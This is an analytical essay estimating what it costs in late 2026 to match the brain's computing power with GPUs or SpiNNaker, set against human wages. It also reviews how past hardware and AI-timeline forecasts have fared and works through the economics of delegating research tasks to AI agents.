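AI Impacts priced communication and storage separately. A machine that could match the brain's internal communication, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS), would have cost $200 million to $7 billion, or $4,700 to $170,000 an hour including energy. AI Impacts assumed the brain stores 10 to 100 terabytes, which would require $300 to $3,000 worth of disks, or 0.7 to 7 cents an hour.

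These prices can't be added to get a total cost, because a supercomputer bought for its TEPS also comes with FLOP/s. The storage price is for slow disks, and the fast memory that a brain simulation needs costs far more.

### The price in late 2026

The installed GB300 rack supplies 2×10¹⁵ FLOP/s for $2.30 an hour, so p is now about $1.15×10⁻¹⁵. That is nearly 90 times lower than the price Grace used, though part of the fall comes from counting 16-bit operations. Running Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's compute would cost about $12 an hour instead of $1,000, if the hardware ran at peak speed.

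The table applies the 2026 price to the five reference values from Carlsmith's range and from Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation estimates. For owned GPUs, "realistic" means busy 80% of the time and running at 30% of peak. For H100s rented at $2.74 an hour, it means running at 30% of peak with no adjustment for idle time, because the customer is assumed to stop paying when the work is done.

| Machine | Owned, full utilisation | Owned, realistic | Rented, full utilisation | Rented, realistic |
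|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.03 | $0.09 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | $1.15 | $4.80 | $2.74 | $9.10 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | $115 | $480 | $274 | $910 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | $1,150 | $4,800 | $2,740 | $9,100 |
| 10²² FLOP/s | $12 million | $48 million | $27 million | $91 million |
| Brain-sized SpiNNaker, project cost | $40,000 | $3.6 million | – | – |
| Brain-sized SpiNNaker, components only (assumed) | $4,700 | $430,000 | – | – |

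On Carlsmith's central estimate, the arithmetic costs between $1 and $10 an hour. The price varies by a factor of about eight depending on whether the hardware is owned or rented and whether the calculation assumes peak or realistic speed, and by a factor of 10,000 between Carlsmith's low and high estimates.

At the lowest estimate, a brain needs only a two-hundredth of a B300, so an owner could run many copies of an AI on one GPU and split the cost among them. The highest estimate, 10²² FLOP/s, would require five million GPUs at peak speed, or about 21 million at realistic utilisation.

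Assuming 30% of peak is probably too optimistic for the emulation rows. At the 1% achieved on LineShine, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would cost about $144,000 an hour on owned GPUs, and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cost $144.

These prices cover arithmetic but not memory. Storing every synapse of a human brain at four bytes each takes 1,400 to 14,000 B300s, which cost $3,200 to $32,000 an hour to own even if they are always in use. That is thousands of times the price of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The cheap rows of the table therefore apply to a program that does the brain's work without keeping a separate record for each synapse, or to one whose stored data many copies can share. The memory price applies to a synapse-by-synapse model of one person's brain.

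A simulation that runs slower than real time needs more than an hour of computing to reproduce an hour of thinking. The K computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of a network with 2% of the brain's neurons. At that speed, an hour of the network's activity would take 2,400 hours to simulate, which would have cost about $91 million at AI Impacts' figure of $38,000 an hour.

The SpiNNaker rows do not use the FLOP/s estimate. Eighty-six machines, each priced at the cost of the University of Manchester's project, would cost about $1.7 billion, or $39,000 an hour over five years. Electricity and cooling add $800 an hour. Instead of the design target for neurons per chip, the "realistic" column uses the number that researchers simulated in the 2019 cortical test. Both columns assume that the machines run continuously.

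The last row leaves out the design work and assumes, for illustration, that components account for a tenth of the project cost. Even if the components were free, electricity and cooling would cost $800 an hour, so the true figure at the design target must be between $800 and $40,000 an hour. A modern GPU reaches Carlsmith's central estimate for a few dollars an hour, but it doesn't store the 86 trillion synapses that SpiNNaker's design allows for.

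### The electricity bill

A B300 GPU draws up to 1,400 watts, but the electricity bill also covers the rest of the server, other computing equipment and the facility itself. A full GB300 rack draws up to 140 kilowatts, or 1,940 watts per GPU. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other losses add another 14% in a typical AI data centre, bringing the total to about 2,200 watts per GPU.

Half a B300 supplies 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at peak, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Running it takes about 1.1 kilowatts, or 55 times the brain's 20 watts. American industrial customers paid an average of 9.17 cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2026, so the electricity would cost 10 cents an hour. If the program reached only 30% of peak while the chips drew full power, matching the estimate would take 3.7 kilowatts and cost 34 cents an hour.

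| FLOP/s at peak | Power | Multiple of the brain's 20 watts | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 11 W | 0.6 | $0.001 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.1 kW | 55 | $0.10 |
| 10¹⁷ | 110 kW | 5,500 | $10 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 MW | 55,000 | $100 |
| 10²² | 11 GW | 550 million | $1 million |

The brain's advantage in energy efficiency is large if the 10¹⁵ estimate is right, but energy is cheap. Twenty watts of electricity costs less than a fifth of a cent an hour, so a machine that uses 55 times as much power costs only about ten cents an hour more to run. Its owner spends far more on the hardware than on running it. With Epoch's inputs, electricity for a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total cost. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* puts electricity at $1.3 billion a year for a site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks,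 and hardware depreciation at six times the electricity bill.

Food also costs more than electricity per unit of energy. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 410 kilocalories a day. If 2,000 kilocalories of food cost $10, feeding the brain costs about $2 a day, or 9 cents an hour, nearly the same as the cost of electricity for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

The efficiency gap matters much more at the high end. A machine with 10²² FLOP/s would need the output of about eleven large nuclear reactors, and cheaper chips would not remove the need to build those reactors.

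## How far hardware prices must fall to undercut a wage, and when

At late-2026 prices and realistic utilisation, matching Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power costs a hardware owner about $4.80 an hour, and matching his high estimate costs $480 an hour. Whether either price is low enough to replace a worker depends on what that worker costs to employ.

### The break-even price

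The break-even price is the hourly price of computing at which a machine costs as much as the worker it replaces. It differs from the wage because payroll taxes, insurance and paid leave raise it, while the cost of anything else the machine needs lowers it. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and costs the employer another $12. If a program does the same work, but a colleague who also costs $42 an hour has to spend six minutes checking each hour of it, the break-even price is $42 − $4.20, or $37.80.

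A company that buys its hardware needs to turn the hourly figure into a budget. AI Impacts' figure of $2.6 million for a $100-an-hour worker assumes a machine that works around the clock for three years. That machine would do the work of 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, and $2.6 million is what they would cost over the same period. If the job exists only during office hours and the machine has no other use, the employer can justify spending only $624,000.

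| Cost of the worker per hour | Hours the machine works per week | Service life | Hardware budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 168 | 5 years | $4.4 million |
| $100 | 168 | 3 years | $2.6 million |
| $100 | 40 | 3 years | $624,000 |
| $30 | 168 | 3 years | $788,000 |
| $30 | 40 | 3 years | $187,000 |
| $10 | 40 | 3 years | $62,000 |

The budget also has to cover electricity and a place to put the machine. For a GB300 rack kept for three years, these come to about a seventh of the hourly cost, so they would reduce the $2.6 million to about $2.25 million.

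### Moravec's $1,000 brain

Moravec set a far lower threshold of $1,000 for a machine's "brain". The supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and had at most a few hundredths of the power he thought a brain needed. He saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when scientists needed it for simulations and millions of people were available to hire.

He was right about those machines. If a $20 million supercomputer ran at three million MIPS, enough of them to match a brain would have cost about $25,000 an hour over three years. But that only rules out the supercomputers of 1998, and a machine could cost far less than $20 million and still far more than $1,000.

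Grace objected that a $1,000 brain would cost only $0.16 an hour, and proposed a threshold of about $1 million instead. That figure assumes a machine that lasts three years and replaces someone earning around $50 an hour. To earn back $1 million at that rate, the machine would have to work about 128 hours a week. With a 40-hour week, the threshold would be nearer $300,000, which is still 300 times Moravec's $1,000.

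Moravec's figure makes more sense as a condition for AI research. He thought the research had to wait for computing power to become more affordable, and researchers need machines to experiment on for years before anything they build can do paid work. AI companies have been willing to spend much more on experiments than he expected.

### The falls still needed

The table divides the hourly price of each machine by three levels of employment cost. The middle one, $30 an hour, is roughly what the median full-time worker in the United States earns, before overheads. The prices in the FLOP/s rows are for owned GPUs at realistic utilisation. "Closed" means the hardware is already cheaper than the worker.

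| Machine | Price per hour | Fall needed for $10 | Fall needed for $30 | Fall needed for $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | $0.05 | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | $4.80 | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | $480 | 48-fold | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | $4,800 | 480-fold | 160-fold | 48-fold |
| 10²² FLOP/s | $48 million | 4.8 million-fold | 1.6 million-fold | 480,000-fold |
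| GPUs that store every synapse | $3,200 to $32,000 | 320 to 3,200-fold | 110 to 1,100-fold | 32 to 320-fold |
| Brain-sized SpiNNaker, design target | $40,000 | 4,000-fold | 1,300-fold | 400-fold |
| Brain-sized SpiNNaker, density measured in 2019 | $3.6 million | 360,000-fold | 120,000-fold | 36,000-fold |

On the low and central estimates, hardware already undercuts even badly paid workers. At the same prices, $30 an hour pays for about 6×10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If the brain needs less than this, the cost of hardware no longer protects the median worker's job. Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would cost $48 an hour, which is too expensive to undercut the median worker but would undercut someone paid $100 an hour.

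At the central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, hardware costs only slightly less than the lowest wage, and this margin depends on how much of the chip's peak speed the program uses. The largest brain simulation achieved 1% of peak speed. At that rate, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cost $144 an hour, which would again be more than each of the three wages.

Cheaper chips alone could not bring SpiNNaker's cost down to any wage in the table, because electricity and cooling at the design target cost eight times the highest wage.

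### AI Impacts' forecast

To turn a gap into a date, AI Impacts used this formula in 2017:

T = log_R (H / C)

As before, T is the number of years until the gap closes and R is the yearly growth factor. H is the computing speed per dollar that a machine needs to match a person's cost, and C is the speed per dollar that hardware offers.

The earliest date in AI Impacts' range combines the lowest H with the highest C, and the latest date does the opposite:

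log₁.₁₆ (4×10⁹ / 3×10¹⁰) = −14 years

log₁.₁₆ (1.3×10¹¹ / 3×10⁸) = 41 years

Both lines use the slowest growth rate, which makes the range as wide as possible. They also set every other input to its extreme, an unlikely combination. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with a probability distribution for each input and got a range of −14 to 22 years. With a much wider set of brain estimates, the range was −31 to 99 years.

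These calculations put the chance that cheap enough hardware already existed at 20% to 40%. AI Impacts gave the narrower brain estimates 60% of the weight and the wider ones 40%. This produced a 30% chance that the hardware had already arrived, a 45% chance that it would arrive between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later. AI Impacts was not confident in these odds.

### The same calculation with current prices

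An installed GB300 system costs about $79,000 per GPU, and each GPU delivers 2×10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or 2.5×10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025 delivered 1.4×10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, which would be about 9×10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar at 16 bits. This figure is higher because the chip's price excludes the server and the building. It also slightly overstates 16-bit performance, since some recent chips reach their highest bit-operation rates at lower precision.

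Epoch AI also estimates that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence range of 36% to 66%. With these two values of C, AI Impacts' values of H and the slowest growth rate of 36%, T ranges from −10 to 5 years. If the GB300 achieves only 30% of its peak speed, the upper end rises to nine years. This is still far below the old upper end of 41 years, partly because nine years have passed, but mostly because prices have fallen faster than 16% a year and nobody now has to use hardware as poor as the worst in the 2017 range.

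The next table shows how long the remaining gaps for GPUs would take to close at 49% a year, with results for 66% and 36% in brackets.

| Machine | Years until it costs $100 an hour | Years until it costs $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 4 (3 to 5) | 7 (5 to 9) |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10 (8 to 13) | 13 (10 to 17) |
| 10²² FLOP/s | 33 (26 to 43) | 36 (28 to 46) |

All of these dates except the top left one require chips to become more energy-efficient as well as cheaper. With chips running at 30% of peak speed, electricity for 10¹⁷ FLOP/s costs about $34 an hour, already more than the $30 wage, and electricity for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s costs about $340.

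### How steady is the price trend?

Long-range forecasts like these are very sensitive to the growth rate. If the rate were 16% a year, the 33 years in the table would become 88.

| Trend | Growth per year | Years for a tenfold fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' slowest rate, 2017 | 16% | 15.5 |
| Top GPUs | 26% | 9.8 |
| GPUs used in machine learning | 40% | 6.9 |
| AI chips sold since 2023 | 49% | 5.8 |
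| Grace's rate, 2015 | 78% | 4 |

The figures for top GPUs and machine learning GPUs come from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, an older study that found doubling times of 2.95 and 2.07 years respectively. As another check, the price has fallen nearly 90-fold from Grace's 2015 figure over eleven and a half years, or tenfold every six years. On the trend Grace expected, it would have fallen about 800-fold.

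Growth has been uneven around this average, with long pauses. According to Epoch AI, price-performance grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300). A trend fitted in mid-2024 would have implied stagnation, and one fitted to 2025 alone would have been far too optimistic. A longer comparison supports the average. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as many bit-operations, so a dollar buys 37 times as many, which is also growth of close to 49% a year.

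Several things could slow the trend:

- **Memory prices.** Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, reports that Nvidia's largest customers will pay more from early 2027 because memory has become more expensive. At 49% a year, a 15% rise cancels about four months of progress. It matters more for programs that need a great deal of memory, as brain simulations do.
- **Data movement.** Epoch AI's figures are for peak arithmetic speed, and memory bandwidth has improved more slowly.
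- **The limits of miniaturisation.** People have predicted this one too early before. Moravec recalled engineers warning in the mid-1970s that chips could not shrink much further, when their finest details were about 3 micrometres across, and similar warnings in 1996 at 0.1 micrometres. Chips kept improving both times. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of the end, but two recoveries don't guarantee a third.

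Competition could make hardware prices fall faster. Nvidia earns a high margin on its chips, whereas Google pays closer to the cost of production for the chips it designs itself. By Epoch AI's figures, Google gets 2.5 times as much performance per dollar from its TPU v6e as an Nvidia customer gets from a GB300. If competition forced Nvidia's prices down to that level, buyers would gain more than two years of normal progress at once, but the gain would not recur once the margin was gone.

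### Why cheap hardware is not the same as capable AI

AI Impacts calls software "human-level" if it uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does. Nothing requires real software to have exactly that efficiency. If e is its efficiency relative to the brain, the hardware cost gap becomes

G = B × p / (e × w)

where, as before, B is the brain estimate, p the price of one FLOP/s for an hour and w the worker's hourly cost. Software that needs 100 operations for every one of the brain's has an e of 0.01. The right price for a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s brain is then the one in the 10¹⁷ row. Software that is 100 times more efficient than the brain moves a 10¹⁷ brain to the 10¹⁵ row. Capable AI can therefore arrive long before the date in a hardware forecast or long after it, because better software can make up for expensive hardware and cheap hardware can make up for wasteful software.

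The main disagreement behind the forecasts is how far hardware can substitute for knowing the right methods. At the extremes Grace described, the brain may use simple methods that somebody will find soon after researchers can afford enough computing power, or it may use methods that nobody has thought of and that no realistic amount of hardware would make up for not knowing.

If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is right, hardware to match a brain became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009, but no wave of automation followed. Either any software people could then write needed more computing power than he estimated, or hardware wasn't the main obstacle. Grace pointed out that if hardware passed this price threshold and nothing much happened, that would rule out the view that hardware is all that matters. Higher estimates can't yet be tested this way, because the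 hardware they require became affordable only recently or is still too expensive.

Training is a separate obstacle, because a laboratory that can easily afford to run a system may still be unable to afford to train it. Training means running the system a very large number of times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about five million games of Go during training, as Carlsmith notes.

Moravec noted that an animal has to learn everything for itself, whereas a robot can copy what another robot has learned. He imagined factory supercomputers, with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's computing power, that would do the learning once and distribute the results. But he still based his forecast date on the price of the robot's computer, not the factory's.

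### Cotra's forecast of training

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) instead used the brain to estimate the cost of training an AI system. Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, drew on his work. She wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined that impact as making economic growth about ten times faster.

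The main version of the calculation goes like this:

1. **Start with the brain.** The median estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.
2. **Adjust for software.** Cotra guessed that a transformative system built with the methods of 2020 would need about ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
3. **Estimate the amount of training data.** A network of that size would have about 3×10¹⁴ parameters. From the way data requirements had grown with network size in earlier systems, it would need about 10¹³ training examples.
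4. **Multiply by the length of an example.** If the system has to run for H seconds before it finds out how well it did, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × H = 10²⁹ × H FLOP. With ranges instead of single values, the centre was nearer 10³⁰ × H.

H could be a second for a task like predicting the next word, or decades if the system has to learn from the results of very long projects. That is a billionfold difference, so Cotra gave separate weights to short, medium and long values. She also included other estimates of the training requirement. The lowest, 10²⁴ FLOP, was the computation a brain does while growing up (10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years). The highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, was the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution.

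Finally, Cotra projected when somebody could afford the training. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and keep growing. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

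At the price of an installed GB300, a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost about $320 billion at peak speed and $1.3 trillion at realistic utilisation. Running the finished system at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would cost $48 an hour. The $1.3 trillion would add only about $5 to each hour's cost if it were spread over ten million copies working around the clock for three years. Training costs therefore matter a lot for when capable AI arrives but, provided that it sells widely, much less for whether it undercuts wages.

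Cheaper chips also account for a fairly small part of the growth in training computation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year. A 49% annual improvement in price-performance accounts for about a quarter of that growth, counted in orders of magnitude. Most of the rest comes from companies buying more chips and running them for longer.

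### How the forecasts have fared

Moravec's hardware forecast was close. He expected $1,000 to buy 100 million MIPS in the 2020s, which Grace converted to 3×10¹³ FLOP/s. At the price of an installed GB300, $1,000 buys 2.5×10¹³ FLOP/s, although nobody sells $1,000 portions of a rack. If we instead count one FLOP per instruction, he was still only four times too optimistic. That is impressive for a forecast made 28 years ago, especially since he thought computer performance was then doubling every 12 months and that the pace might increase.

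According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. The 2010 forecast failed, and in 2009 he wrote that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years.

Sandberg and Bostrom forecast when a $1 million project could buy enough computing power for a brain emulation. They gave one date based on the price trend for supercomputers and a later one based on the trend for commodity computers. In late 2026, $1 million buys about 2.5×10¹⁶ FLOP/s of installed GB300s. The last column shows this amount growing at 49% a year.

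| Emulation | FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend | Commodity trend | From late-2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 | 2036 |
| Ion channels and currents | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 | 2059 |
| Metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 | 2076 |

The 2019 date was wrong, since $1 million still buys only a fortieth of the computing power required. In every row the new projection falls between their two dates and nearer the later one. Grace forecast that the cost of running the spiking network would fall to $100 an hour in 2027. At peak speed it still costs $1,150 an hour, so at the current rate of decline her forecast was about six years too early.

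Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029, and he has kept to that date. It is too soon to judge that prediction, but it no longer looks eccentric. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Hardware that delivers 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, Kurzweil's estimate of what is needed, now costs less per hour than a worker paid $100 an hour.

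Cotra's forecasts of hardware and spending were roughly right, but the same review considers her date about twenty years too late because she underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. The review takes its numbers from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check a later version of the model by Tom Davidson. Effective computing power, which combines hardware, spending and algorithms, was forecast to grow 3.6-fold a year but grew 10.7-fold. After five years, the forecast is too low by a factor of more than 200. With the corrected growth rates, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

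Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she expected slower progress on a transformative task. She said she spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that progress looks much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one.

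The software adjustment in the second step has a deeper problem. Cotra based it partly on comparisons between human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. They therefore contain little information about how good AI algorithms were in 2020, which the adjustment was supposed to measure.

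AI Futures Project judges the record of brain-based forecasting to be surprisingly good, and thinks Moravec and Kurzweil did better than their contemporaries probably would have. That seems fair for the hardware and for roughly when AI became capable, but the record is weaker support for the brain estimates themselves. A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only about six years at current rates, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about the brain and still predict a reasonable decade.

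The same group now extrapolates from AI systems' performance on coding tasks, which it considers better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Cotra had moved her median to about 2040 by 2022. Even forecasts based on coding tasks can quickly become outdated. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her predictions for software engineering in 2026, made that January, already seemed much too conservative.

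## What AI systems that do human work cost today

Employers can now buy AI that writes software and runs research experiments, so they can see what machine labour costs without estimating it from the brain's computing power.

### The arithmetic behind a token

Most of these systems are language models, which read and write text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and produce one token at a time. For each token, the model multiplies every active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two FLOPs per parameter. Only active parameters count, because a mixture-of-experts model uses just some of its parameters for any one token. If a model has 100 billion active parameters and writes 50 tokens a second, it needs:

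2 FLOPs × 10¹¹ parameters × 50 tokens per second = 10¹³ FLOP/s

This is the bottom of Carlsmith's range and a hundredth of his central estimate. The model also writes faster than people talk. According to *More than MACs*, people speak about 200 words a minute, or roughly seven tokens a second at two tokens per word. At that pace the model would use only 1.3×10¹² FLOP/s.

Such a model evidently needs far less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the work it does well, but 10¹³ FLOP/s may not be enough for everything a brain does. The calculation is another use of the functional method, and again nobody knows what share of the brain the program's work corresponds to. Where the model fails, it may need more parameters or only better training, and we can't determine which from the FLOP count.

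At late-2026 prices for owned GPUs and realistic utilisation, 10¹³ FLOP/s costs five cents an hour, and the example model writes 180,000 tokens in that time. At the list prices in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), the same output costs $1.80 from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $9 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Those models may be larger than the example model, and their prices also have to cover training, staff and profit. The two-FLOP rule also leaves out some of the computation.

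One omission is the length of the text. A model relates each new token to the earlier ones, and this takes more computation as the text grows. In a standard design with 100 layers, each 10,000 numbers wide (about 120 billion parameters), relating one token to 50,000 earlier ones takes:

4 × 100 × 10,000 × 50,000 = 2×10¹¹ FLOPs

That equals the rule's figure for the parameters, so the true total is twice that figure. With 500,000 earlier tokens, the total would be about eleven times the rule's figure, although many models use shortcuts that reduce it.

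The rule also ignores memory. At one byte per parameter, a GPU has to read 100 gigabytes of weights for each token, or 5 terabytes per second at 50 tokens a second. Serving one user would then use over 60% of a B300's memory bandwidth but only 0.5% of its arithmetic speed. The GPU time would cost about $1.40 an hour, compared with about one cent if arithmetic were the only limit. AI companies get closer to the lower figure by batching their users' requests.

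Finally, a job often needs more than one stream of tokens. Employers increasingly use agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results. Employers may run several agents at once or have several attempt the same problem.

### When an attempt is worth its cost

Suppose an employer lets an AI try a task and has somebody check the result. If the attempt fails, a person does the task after all. Let a be the cost of the attempt, c the cost of checking it, s the chance of success and h the cost of having a person do the task. The expected cost with AI is a + c + (1 − s)h, which is less than h when:

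a + c < s × h

The condition is the same if the employer keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, because that takes 1/s attempts on average. This average assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, but in practice a model that fails a task once will often fail it again.

OpenAI has published figures for its own researchers that can go into this formula. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, estimates how often agents complete the tasks that researchers hand to them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) gives the main results. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. Take a three-hour task and a researcher who costs $150 an hour:

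s × h = 0.46 × 3 × $150 = $207

A 15-minute check costs $37.50, so the attempt is worthwhile if it costs less than about $170. At March's success rate the limit would have been $66.

An attempt saves an average of 0.46 × 3 = 1.38 hours of work, so if checking it takes longer than about 83 minutes, the employer loses money even when the AI is free. If the checker also misses a mistake in one attempt in twenty, and each of those mistakes costs $2,000 to fix, the average cost of an attempt rises by $100, about half of the $207 in labour that it saves.

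In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. This figure is per day rather than per task, so the table shows how many three-hour tasks the agents would have to attempt each day to justify the spending at a 46% success rate.

| Cost of the researcher per hour | No checking | 15 minutes per check | 30 minutes per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 12 | 15 | 19 |
| $500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

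Nineteen half-hour checks take nine and a half hours, so a researcher who costs $150 an hour could not finish them in a normal working day. Someone who costs $500 an hour, or $1 million a year, would need only three hours of checking. AI is therefore easier to justify when staff are well paid, and OpenAI's researchers probably cost closer to $500 an hour than $150.

The table is too strict in two ways. First, OpenAI pays what it costs to run the models, not the list price. If that cost is a quarter of the list price, all the numbers fall by a factor of four. Second, researchers also use agents for other things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, found notable growth in their use for technical help and for monitoring training runs.

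An average success rate also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. If either kind of task took staff three hours to do and 15 minutes to review, a company with $150-an-hour staff could pay up to $318 per attempt at a check but only $75 per attempt at a coding task.

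Agents can be worth more on long tasks even though they fail more often. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. At 35%, an attempt at a six-hour task saves 2.1 hours on average, compared with 1.38 for the three-hour task. However, OpenAI reported in September that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and the time they spent should be counted in c.

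The success rates are uncertain. In the September report, an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and it left out cases where the result was unclear. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so 46% is not the success rate for a researcher's whole job. The mix of tasks changed during the year, and some of the improvement may come from people learning what agents are good at, though that still counts as a saving for an employer.

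### The MIT study of vision tasks

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT tried to compare the cost of automating tasks across the whole American economy with the wages that would be saved. They looked at tasks that a computer vision system could take over, such as inspecting goods for defects. They surveyed people who knew the tasks to find out how accurate a system would need to be, then estimated the cost of building and running one that good.

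"Beyond AI Exposure", a 2024 paper on computer vision, gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking the quality of ingredients makes up about 6% of their work, so automating it would save around $14,000 a year, far less than a custom vision system would cost. Across the economy, the paper finds that firms would profit from automating tasks that account for 23% of the wages paid for vision work.

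The 23% figure is a share of wages for particular tasks, but press accounts often present it as a share of jobs. Rogelberg (2026), for example, writes in *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee* that using AI would make financial sense for just 23% of the "roles" that depend mainly on vision. Most jobs also include many other tasks, so a bakery that bought a camera system would still need bakers.

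Rogelberg also cites the study to support the claim that AI costs more than people, but the main expense in the study was developing a system for each use, not computing. A bakery chain with a thousand times as many bakers would save $14 million a year from much the same development work. General models that can interpret pictures have since removed a good part of that expense, because their makers spread it over all their customers. The 23% figure therefore reflects the methods of 2024, although a bakery would still have to install the camera and connect it to a system that uses its output.

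### Costs measured against human labour

Later studies measured what AI attempts cost. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed quotes two results from METR, a group that tests AI systems. In METR's 2025 study of software tasks, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human engineer would have cost at an assumed $143.61 an hour. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, an eight-hour agent run cost about $123, while METR paid its human experts about $1,855.

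The first result covers only runs that succeeded. If half of all attempts fail, the cost per success doubles, from a tenth to a fifth. The RE-Bench figures compare the cost per attempt, regardless of the quality of the results. Even so, the AI was cheap enough that a modest success rate would have justified using it, provided that checking was quick.

Milkweed used these results to estimate that an hour of expert labour corresponds to about $6 of AI, or half an hour on an H100. An H100 can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so this averages 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s over the hour, which is within a factor of two of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The agreement is largely a coincidence, because Milkweed calculated GPU time from prices that include the seller's margin, and the estimate applies only to tasks that models could already do.

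METR measures AI models' time horizons, the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that they complete half the time. Time horizons have grown quickly, but the philosopher Toby Ord points out that they don't account for cost. Over seven years, models' parameter counts grew about 4,000-fold, and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. If task length and the cost of attempting a task both tripled each year, AI would keep costing the same fraction of what human labour costs. If costs grew faster, automation could become possible long before it became affordable.

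The usual way of testing AI models makes it hard to see what it costs to use them for human work. Evaluators often increase spending on a model until its score stops improving, then report that score, according to a note on measuring ability by METR (2026). The note describes an alternative, which is to fix a score and find the least spending needed to reach it. An employer can compare that amount with a wage, but only for tasks the model can do at all.

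The costs of running an AI and checking its work limit how long a task can be and still be worth delegating. Suppose that a model's success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one time horizon. If an attempt costs a tenth as much as a person and checking is free, delegation saves money when the success rate is above 10%, or for tasks up to 3.3 horizons long. If checking costs another tenth, the limit falls to 2.3 horizons. With that checking cost, making the AI free would only raise the limit back to 3.3. On these assumptions, an employer gains more from a model with a longer horizon than from a cheaper one.

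The assumption about halving seems too pessimistic for OpenAI's agents. It implies that a 46% success rate at three hours would fall to 21% at six, but the company reported 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Either long tasks are less prone to failure than this model suggests, or researchers choose more carefully which long tasks to delegate.

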